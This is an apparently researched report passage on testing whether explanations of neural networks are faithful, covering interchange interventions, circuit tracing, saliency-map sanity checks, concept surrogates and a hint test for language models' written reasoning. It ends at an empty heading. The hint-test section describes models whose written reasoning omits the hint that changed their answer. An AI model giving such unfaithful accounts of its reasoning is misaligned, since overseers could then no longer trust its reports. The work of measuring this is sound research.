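$$N\big(x,\; h \leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x,\; v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

N is the network's output and A is the algorithm's. The map assigns the group of hidden units h to the variable v. On the left, the experimenter runs the network on the input x but overwrites h with the values it takes on a different input x'. On the right, the experimenter does the same to v in the algorithm. The two sides should be equal for every pair of inputs.

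Overwriting a hidden unit's value tests whether the unit influences the output. Observation alone can mislead, because a unit might be active whenever b or c is 1 and still have no influence. A description that gives such a unit a role in the decision would be false, and only changing the unit would reveal the error.

The definition also allows a description to omit details that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a hidden unit holds the sum of b and c, so its value is 0, 1 or 2, and the next unit responds to 1 and 2 in the same way. The map can count 0 as "no" and both 1 and 2 as "yes" for the variable "b or c". The description does not distinguish one active input from two, but no interchange will reveal an error, because the rest of the network does not use that difference. If the next unit responded differently to 2, the description would be false.

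With large language models, researchers don't expect the condition to hold for every pair. They aim for an approximate version and report how often the condition holds.

### Two networks with identical outputs

The function "a and (b or c)" is small enough for the test to be done by hand. The description being tested first computes "b or c" and then combines the result with a. Two networks compute this function in different ways. Network 1 has a hidden unit for "b or c", while Network 2 has one for "a and b" and another for "a and c". The description's output matches that of both networks on every input.

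We now run each network on the input (0,0,1), where a and b are 0 and c is 1, and record the hidden values. Then we run it on (1,0,0) and overwrite its hidden values with the recorded ones. In the description, "b or c" is 1 for the first input. Copying that 1 into the second run, where a is 1, should change the output from 0 to 1.

| | Hidden values on (0,0,1) | Hidden values on (1,0,0) | Normal output on (1,0,0) | Output after copying |
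|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 behaves as predicted. In Network 2, a is 0 on (0,0,1), so both hidden units are 0, the copy changes nothing, and the output stays at 0. The description is therefore false of Network 2, although comparing ordinary outputs could not have shown this.

With eight inputs there are 64 ordered pairs. Network 1 matches the description on all of them and Network 2 on 40, or 62.5 percent. Researchers call this share the interchange intervention accuracy. But even a hidden unit that the rest of the network ignores would score 81 percent here, because according to the description, copying should leave the output unchanged in 52 of the 64 pairs. An evaluator should therefore ask for both the overall score and the score on the pairs where the output should change. In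 this example there are 12 such pairs, and the ignored unit scores zero on them.

Without the intermediate step, the description would be true of both networks because it would leave out the hidden units. The two-step description gives more information, so it can be wrong in more ways.

### When the map can be anything

In the example, each variable had its own hidden unit. This is seldom true of real networks, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the hidden values into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into hidden values. A procedure called distributed alignment search trains the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's.

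Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates. They assume that the network represents each concept along fixed directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that if the alignment map may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

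- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. They concede that some networks may not be able to produce every output, though this seems rare in practice.

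The assumptions about information and outputs suggest why such a map can always succeed. If every input produces a different hidden state, the map can in effect identify the input and carry out the algorithm's calculation itself, even though the description attributes that calculation to the network. If every output is reachable, the map can then convert the swapped coordinates into a hidden state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

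The false description fails for Network 2 because the network loses information. Its hidden units are both 0 on (0,0,1) and on (1,0,0), so no map can tell these inputs apart. But units in real networks hold decimal numbers. If each of the eight inputs produced slightly different values, such as 0.01 in one case and 0.02 in another, a complicated enough map could use the differences to tell the inputs apart, and the false description would pass.

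Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps by training. In one experiment, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to judge whether "are the first two lists equal?" had the same answer as "are the last two lists equal?". With linear maps, the scores for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer. An observer might have concluded that the network handles these equalities in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, and the apparent finding about location disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

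A different algorithm for the same task copies the first list and does everything else in one step. It stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps had too little capacity for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use to study training. The models had to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, ever learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size while their weights were still random. A random network can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem,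 which assumes that the network can.

### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues recommend allowing only linear maps when there is good reason to think that a network stores the relevant concepts linearly. Otherwise, they think the map's accuracy must be weighed against its complexity. LIME's complexity penalty reflects the same trade-off for the explanation itself, and here the trade-off also applies to the map that links the explanation to the network.

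The same trouble arose earlier with probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's hidden states. A powerful enough probe can memorize the answers. Researchers responded by measuring how much a probe could memorize, or by reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that these responses never settled the question.

Testing the map on new material also helps. Scores dropped sharply when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. But the scores in the main experiments already came from examples outside the training set, so success on new inputs of the same kind isn't enough.

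The results for the 410-million-weight model give linear maps some support. The model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance, while the most complex map scored close to perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

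The easiest safeguard for an evaluator is probably to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is about as high there, the original score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively, and they linked variables directly to small groups of neurons instead of training flexible maps. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

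The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step, and found 159 assignments with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting instead from the network, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Each circuit had an average of 536 ways to label its units with logical operations that were consistent with the units' values.

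The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations.

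These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though both locations are correct if one unit computes a value and a later unit passes it on. The circuit labels also had to fit only the values that occurred in normal runs, a weaker requirement than the interchange test. The perfect scores for two different algorithms in one network are harder to dismiss.

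In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by choosing the simplest. They also question whether one more unit is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for every internal state or give a causal reason for leaving a component out. They also favor testing an explanation in several independent ways.

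Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may also not need to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. Whether uniqueness matters depends on the question. Two explanations of the loan network might differ on the order of its calculations but both have postal code deciding the outcome, and the applicant could then rely on either. If they differed on postal code, passing the test of prediction and control would not be enough. An evaluator who knows of rival explanations should check whether they agree on the point in question.

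Most of this evidence comes from toy networks. In one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that large language models might be different, but want anyone who believes this to show why the problem would go away.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name the distinction that the two-network example relies on. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, which this report calls output agreement. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's. The description "first b or c, then combine with a" is behaviorally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to Network 1.

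They also claim that an explanation has something definite to match. They argue that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up some of the structure of the world, and that its internal steps are already an implicit explanation of its outputs. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and hold that it is unique.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their argument from the philosophy of science, where many philosophers think that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network's successful predictions on new data would likewise be an extraordinary coincidence if its internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. By the same reasoning, they argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the network's internal values at every layer, and changing those values has the expected effects,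 the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The non-uniqueness results weaken both steps. A network's success is a reason to think that it has some internal structure, but not that only one description fits that structure. The XOR networks do their task and still pass the interchange test with more than one algorithm. Powerful alignment maps are a problem for the second step because they can produce a perfect score even on a random network. Under the argument, such a score would be a miraculous coincidence, but it occurs because the map learned to produce the right answers.

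Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their definition requires a match with the network's actual values, which rules out an elaborate map. This would answer much of Sutter and colleagues' result. But the network's values are rows of decimal numbers, so some rule has to connect them to "b or c", and Méloux and colleagues show that even simple rules allow competing explanations.

Uniqueness is easy to defend for the complete record of a calculation, but nobody can use that record as an explanation. For any shorter explanation, uniqueness is best treated as a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, which suggests that one network can have many good summaries. They also leave open whether a summary that people can understand always exists. These doubts don't affect the distinction between matching outputs and matching steps.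 That distinction requires only that some descriptions be wrong about the steps, and the two-step description is clearly wrong about Network 2.

### Circuit tracing in a language model

With circuit tracing, Anthropic tries to produce such explanations for a working language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company's researchers also used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers explain a model by studying a more readable substitute, called the replacement model.

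A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word's position. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network with millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the internal values at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the outputs of the original MLPs and penalizes it for using many features.

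The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in 50 percent of cases. This figure covers only cases where the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Excluding the easy cases probably lowers the figure, though excluding the original's mistakes may raise it. Small errors also accumulate, because each replaced layer builds on the errors of earlier layers. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the small model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

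A substitute that disagrees with the original model half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer. To study a single prompt, the team therefore builds a second version, the local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the full version uses the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer, while the local version adds the reconstruction error back in, which restores the original MLP outputs. The local version also copies the attention patterns from the original run. These changes guarantee that its output matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

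The result is a graph with arrows from the words of the prompt, through active features, to the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The three main paths in the graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for giving that word's first letter and leads to a feature for saying "DAG".

The added errors appear in the graph as error nodes. These have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows how they influence the answer but not where they come from. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, paths starting from the prompt's words carried 61 percent of the influence on the output, and the rest started at error nodes. In a harder case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled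 words were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

Showing the error lets readers see how much is missing, which is an advantage over most explanations. But even the explained part is too large to read, so the team removes the least influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, their completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

The team separately tested whether the arrows are true of the original model, using the approach that causal abstraction suggests. They suppressed a feature in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Across pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means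 the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses to check.

Sometimes the omitted detail is what the reader wants to know. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended. The graph traces the answer back to the "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

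The transcoder can also misrepresent steps it covers. On a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, in part through "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other.

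*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which reports a one-week project, used a toy network whose true steps were known to test whether a cross-layer transcoder would represent those steps faithfully. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behavior. The usual penalty on active features could encourage this, presumably because a direct route needs fewer of them. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary, consisting of cases where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders imply very different mechanisms for the same behavior.

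According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind jointly replicated and extended the method. Replication makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one team's choices, but if a transcoder favors shortcuts, it would do so whichever team used it. Errors in the suppression experiments grew over many layers, which fits Ladner and Althoff's 2026 results for GPT-2, where the error bounds rose in later layers.

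## Testing whether a heatmap or concept explanation reflects the model

The interchange test needs a rule that links parts of the explanation to internal states of the network, and a heatmap has no such rule. A heatmap implies that some parts of the input matter more to the output than others, and an evaluator can check this by changing the input or the network and seeing what happens.

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human annotations from faithfulness tests, just as they exclude people's opinions of the explanation itself. In a test based on annotations, people mark the words or image regions that justify the correct answer, and the evaluator scores a heatmap by its overlap with their marks. Annotators mark what the model ought to use, but an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong.

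A heatmap's overlap with human annotations measures its plausibility. Suppose the network that classified people as doctors or nurses did rely on faces and hairstyles, as its Grad-CAM heatmaps suggested. Annotators would probably have outlined the stethoscope, so a heatmap that falsely highlighted the stethoscope would have scored better than a faithful one. Overlap is most misleading when the network uses the wrong evidence, which is when evaluators most need a reliable test.

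### Deleting the parts that are said to matter

A deletion test (or erasure test) keeps people out of it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the parts of the input, such as patches or words, from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Remove the top part, for example by painting it grey, then run the network and record the score for the original label.
3. Carry on down the ranking until nothing is left.
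4. Do the same in random order several times and compare.

Suppose a network gives a photograph 100 points for "dog": 50 for the head, 30 for the body, 15 for the grass and 5 for the sky. Heatmap A ranks the parts in that order, while heatmap B ranks them body, sky, head, grass.

| Parts removed | Score, heatmap A | Score, heatmap B | Score, random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
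| 2 | 20 | 65 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Average of the three | 25 | 50 | 50 |

A faster drop in the score means a better ranking, so heatmap A does well. Heatmap B's ranking is no better than random by this measure, because its average is exactly what random removal gives, even though it puts part of the dog first and the score drops by 85 points in three steps.

Researchers use two versions of the test. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when they remove the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when they keep only those parts. Both are easy to interpret in the example because each part adds a fixed number of points, regardless of which other parts are present. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind deletion tests, without endorsing it. The assumption fails when evidence is duplicated,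 as in the earlier example of a photograph with two dogs.

### Damaged inputs

The more common objection, which also applied to occlusion maps, is that a damaged image is unlike the training data. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, divide this into two problems, one of which is that nobody knows how to delete something cleanly. Painting over an object in grey may leave traces, such as its outline, and may affect how the evaluator processes other parts of the image. Averaging the output over many realistic replacements is more accurate but takes far more computation.

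The other problem is that a network can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs, and someone can exploit this. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behavior only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods that rely on such inputs. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and refuse to use them.

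That seems too strict for every purpose. Comparison with random removal controls for some of the effect of damaging the image, particularly if the random holes match the heatmap's in size and shape. An evaluator can also repeat the test with different fillings, such as grey, blur or a computer-generated background. If the ranking of two heatmaps depends on the filling, the test has not shown which is more faithful.

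Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, remove and retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They delete the top-ranked share of pixels from the images, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should come from lost information. Training results vary by chance, so they repeat the training five times for each explanation method and level of removal. On artificial data where they knew which features were informative, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75 percent of the features and began to remove the informative ones.

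*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a retraining test on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which the researchers chose because retraining takes so much computation. Three methods, including Guided Backpropagation, did poorly, since accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did well. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps helped, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, it caught up. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps, so a good retraining score may partly reflect blur.

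Retraining also has a more basic weakness: it tests a different network from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion measures one particular model, while retraining measures a series of new ones and is more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. For example, a faithful explanation of the bank's loan network ranks postal code first, and deleting the postal code changes the network's scores a lot. But a new network trained without postal codes can use debts instead, since the two are correlated in this town. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and the faithful explanation would then get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case, where several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

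A third approach, described in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), is to include inputs with missing pieces when training the original network. Deleting part of an input then produces inputs like those used in training, and the evaluator tests the same network that gives the answers. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa without changing their design. This approach requires control over training, so it can't help someone who has to judge an explanation of a finished network.

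### Scrambling the network

Deletion and retraining tests change the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the input the same and changed the network. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should look different when that learning is removed.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps for the same image before and after. They did this layer by layer from the output down until the whole network was random, and also randomized single layers on their own. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. A network can only learn shuffled labels by memorizing them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Adebayo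 and colleagues compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation is the same whether the network was trained on the correct diagnoses or the random ones, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

They used Inception v3, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. Randomizing the network changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It did not change those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper pictures that users preferred in the Grad-CAM study, no matter how much of the network was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps did change visibly, but they still marked most of the digit, which a casual viewer would find plausible.

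The unchanged heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using any network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance for a very small convolutional network, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the network's detectors are active right around it. That pattern is the same throughout an even area, such as a clear sky, but changes at an edge, so outlines appear even when the detectors' weights are random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Outlines often coincide with the labeled object, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird in the image will take the bird's outline as confirmation.

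Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird's shape was still recognizable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. The maps from before and after stayed similar if the researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label, but when they included the sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so a black background stays at zero and the shape of a white digit shows through regardless of the gradients.

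Failing such a test is a good reason not to use a method to debug a network. Passing is necessary but not sufficient. A program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle, but the speckle would contain no information about which pixels matter. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their tests as checks to run before using a method, not as proof that it works.

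### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a heatmap must depend on the network, but doubt that the experiments show Guided Backpropagation is independent of it. The digit is the only object in the digit pictures, so a random network and a trained one may well both respond to it, and their heatmaps should then look alike. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centered object.

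They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they removed the bottom half from 50 percent of the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. The last task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, here the espresso, determined the correct label. A network fine-tuned on such pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy.

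In all of these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different heatmaps for the trained and the random network. With the pairs, the heatmap for the fine-tuned network marked only the espresso, while the heatmaps for the other networks marked both pictures. Here the evaluator can check the heatmap without relying on anyone's opinion, because the task's design and the network's accuracy together imply which part of the input the network must be using.

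Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures but don't report similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Their results refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, but they don't make the method safe to use on ordinary photographs. Plain gradients changed on those photographs and Guided Backpropagation did not, so the choice of task can't be the whole explanation, and someone using Guided Backpropagation there still can't tell a trained network from an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that, because both methods passed on the new tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer either and may be too weak to choose between methods.

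Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that the type of data also affects the result. Explanations from Integrated Gradients, which had kept the outlines of images, changed completely when the researchers scrambled a language network that judged whether film reviews were positive. A method's results on photographs may therefore not apply to text.

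### How similar is similar?

A randomization test also needs a measure of how similar two heatmaps are, and the choice of measure can determine whether a method passes. Many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as having passed, but by SSIM its heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as those from the two methods that failed.

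Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the image. Without it, the SSIM between the heatmaps before and after scrambling was about half as high. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions after the first layer, so an evaluator using only that measure would miss the effect of the multiplication. The researchers recommend comparing heatmaps with and without the multiplication.

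*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the SSIM between two heatmaps is lowest when one is random noise unrelated to the other. This explains why some noisy gradient methods get the best results in these tests, and why the speckle program above would rank first. The paper warns against using the score to rank methods, because a low score can come from the scrambling or from the method's own noise.

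The threshold for passing is also a choice. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99, because people see a difference below that level, so a heatmap that is still 0.98 similar after scrambling passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer design and reports two correlations for the same heatmaps, finding more similarity with one than with the other. Reporting several measures with their raw values is better than reporting a pass.

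### Concept explanations

Heatmaps show where a network responds but not what it detects there. A concept explanation is meant to add this information by describing an output with a few concepts, such as "wheel" and "window" for the label "car", and giving each an importance. In the methods that Kumar and Ahuja studied, a program finds the concepts automatically, as directions in the network's internal values, and people interpret each direction by looking at the image patches that match it best.

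To test such an explanation, the evaluator needs a surrogate that turns the concepts back into outputs to compare with the network's. Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier surrogates distorted the result. The surrogate from a method called ICE uses the concepts to rebuild the network's internal values, then runs the network's own last layer on them. The one from ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network with about a million weights to do the rebuilding. Neither surrogate uses the concepts' importances, so the importances could be completely wrong without affecting the score. A reader who sees five concepts and their importances also can't do this rebuilding in their head.

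Their own surrogate, SURF, does what a reader might do. It multiplies each concept's value c by its importance α and adds up the results for each class i:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

They then compare all classes, not only the top one, using two measures. The first is the average error in the raw class scores. The second is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives "chair" 90 percent and "stool" 10 percent, and the explanation gives them 60 and 40, this share is 0.3.

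Nobody knows the true faithfulness of most explanations, so Kumar and Ahuja built three that they could rank in advance. The first is perfectly faithful because it is the network's last layer, with its weights split into directions and importances. The second keeps the directions but draws the importances at random. The third draws both at random. They used a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes and averaged over ten random draws. The table gives the share of images on which the surrogate picks the network's label, followed by the probability error.

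| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

The ICE surrogate gives a perfect score to random importances. On these two measures, the ConceptSHAP surrogate does far better with a random explanation than with a perfect one, although its error in the raw scores rose from 1.97 to 168. A surrogate with a million trained weights can apparently learn to produce the right labels from meaningless concepts, much as a flexible alignment map can make a false algorithm pass the interchange test.

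In its own row, SURF with random importances still picks the network's label 97.5 percent of the time, although the probabilities are almost entirely wrong. An evaluator who checked only the labels would have missed the error.

SURF had an advantage in this comparison because it has the same form as the last layer, which is the perfect explanation. Its perfect score therefore follows from the design. Similarly, the ICE surrogate fails with random importances because it ignores them. The check is still useful, because a measure that can't rank these three explanations correctly should not be trusted with harder cases.

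Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on the same network, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. ICE matched the network's label on 98.9 percent of images but had an error of 0.628, and CRAFT matched it on 90.6 percent with an error of 0.878. On a second type of task, estimating age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, which is large given that Kumar and Ahuja reported an average error of 5.14 years for the network itself.

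These figures partly depend on SURF's assumption that concept importances can be multiplied and added to give a class score. CRAFT, for instance, measures importance by how sensitive the output is to a concept, and such numbers may not combine that way. A large error therefore shows that a reader can't combine the concepts this way, but the network may still use them. SURF also covers only the step from the last internal values to the output, so even a perfect score would not show how the network recognized a wheel.

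Researchers also choose how much of the network's output an explanation has to match. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) fitted concept explanations to a network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms. For the finest set of labels, the average distance from the network's outputs was 2.2 when explanations had to match the probabilities of all classes and 23.8 when they had to match only the predicted label. The researchers suggest that matching the label may be enough for someone who wants to understand one prediction, while a developer looking for faults needs an explanation that matches the whole distribution.

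### Choosing a test

The choice of test should start from the claim the user will rely on. Madsen and colleagues recommend fixing a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that works for every method of the same type. If the claim is that this network's score depends on a certain region, the relevant test is to delete that region from the input and rerun the same network, using several ways of filling the gap and a random baseline. Retraining suits a claim about which features carry information in the data. If the claim is that a few concepts add up to the output, the surrogate should only add them up.

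Scrambling the weights takes much less compute than retraining, so it makes sense to do it first, on the evaluator's own images and with more than one similarity measure. It also helps to run the chosen test on explanations of known quality, as Kumar and Ahuja did. For heatmaps, these can be random noise and the output of an edge detector, which are easy to make. If the test ranks either above the heatmap in question, either the heatmap or the test is poor, and a task with a known answer, like the espresso pairs, can help show which.

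Disagreements between tests often have an ordinary explanation. If deleting a feature has a large effect but retraining without it has almost none, the network probably used the feature and the data contain a substitute, as with postal code and debt. The explanation may then be faithful even though the feature isn't indispensable. If only retraining has an effect, the feature is informative, but this network may not be using it. A heatmap that does well on deletion but fails the weight test may mark the right place only because the object's outline is there, so it is unwise to use it to find out what the network has learned.

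Some disagreements between tests are harder to explain. A deletion test had suggested that the concept method HU-MCD was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD. With SURF, this held only for small numbers of concepts, and MCD was better for larger ones. The deletion test removed image regions and counted correct labels, while SURF compared class scores, so neither result refutes the other, and their average would have no clear meaning. An evaluator can say that HU-MCD is more faithful for explanations with few concepts, where both tests agree, but should leave the comparison open for longer ones.

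## Testing whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it got its answer

An evaluator can check a heatmap by deleting the parts of the input it marks. It is much less clear what to change to check a claim in written reasoning, such as "the acid is weak, so the answer is C".

A model's explanation is also likely to sound right whether or not it is accurate. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, developers then optimize them for coherent and helpful responses. Their explanations therefore read like a person's account of their own thinking. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, without access to any record of how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, and the evaluator then gets an explanation of a different decision.

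A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion additions and multiplications for every token it writes, so writing 300 tokens of reasoning takes nearly 5 trillion. Those 300 tokens can describe only a tiny part of that computation.

### The hint test

The best-known test avoids some of these difficulties by planting a cause that the evaluator knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
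2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, for example a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions where the answer moved to the hinted one.
4. Read the written reasoning for those questions and count how often it admits the hint.

The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{texts that admit the hint}}{\text{answers that moved to the hint}}$$

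Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions and the hint changes 60 answers. In 24 of those 60 cases the text acknowledges the hint, so the score is 24/60, or 40 percent. The other 140 questions don't count, even if some of the texts mention the professor and reject the suggestion.

Answers can also move by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence is an easy control for this and worth running. Suppose the irrelevant sentence moves 6 of the 200 answers to the hinted options. Then about 6 of the 60 moves probably had nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful text could not have cited it in those cases. If none of the 24 admissions came from those 6 cases, the corrected score is 24/54, or 44 percent.

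As with the paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon, the evaluator knows from the experiment's design what the model must have used. The score therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good reason, but it covers only the planted factor.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

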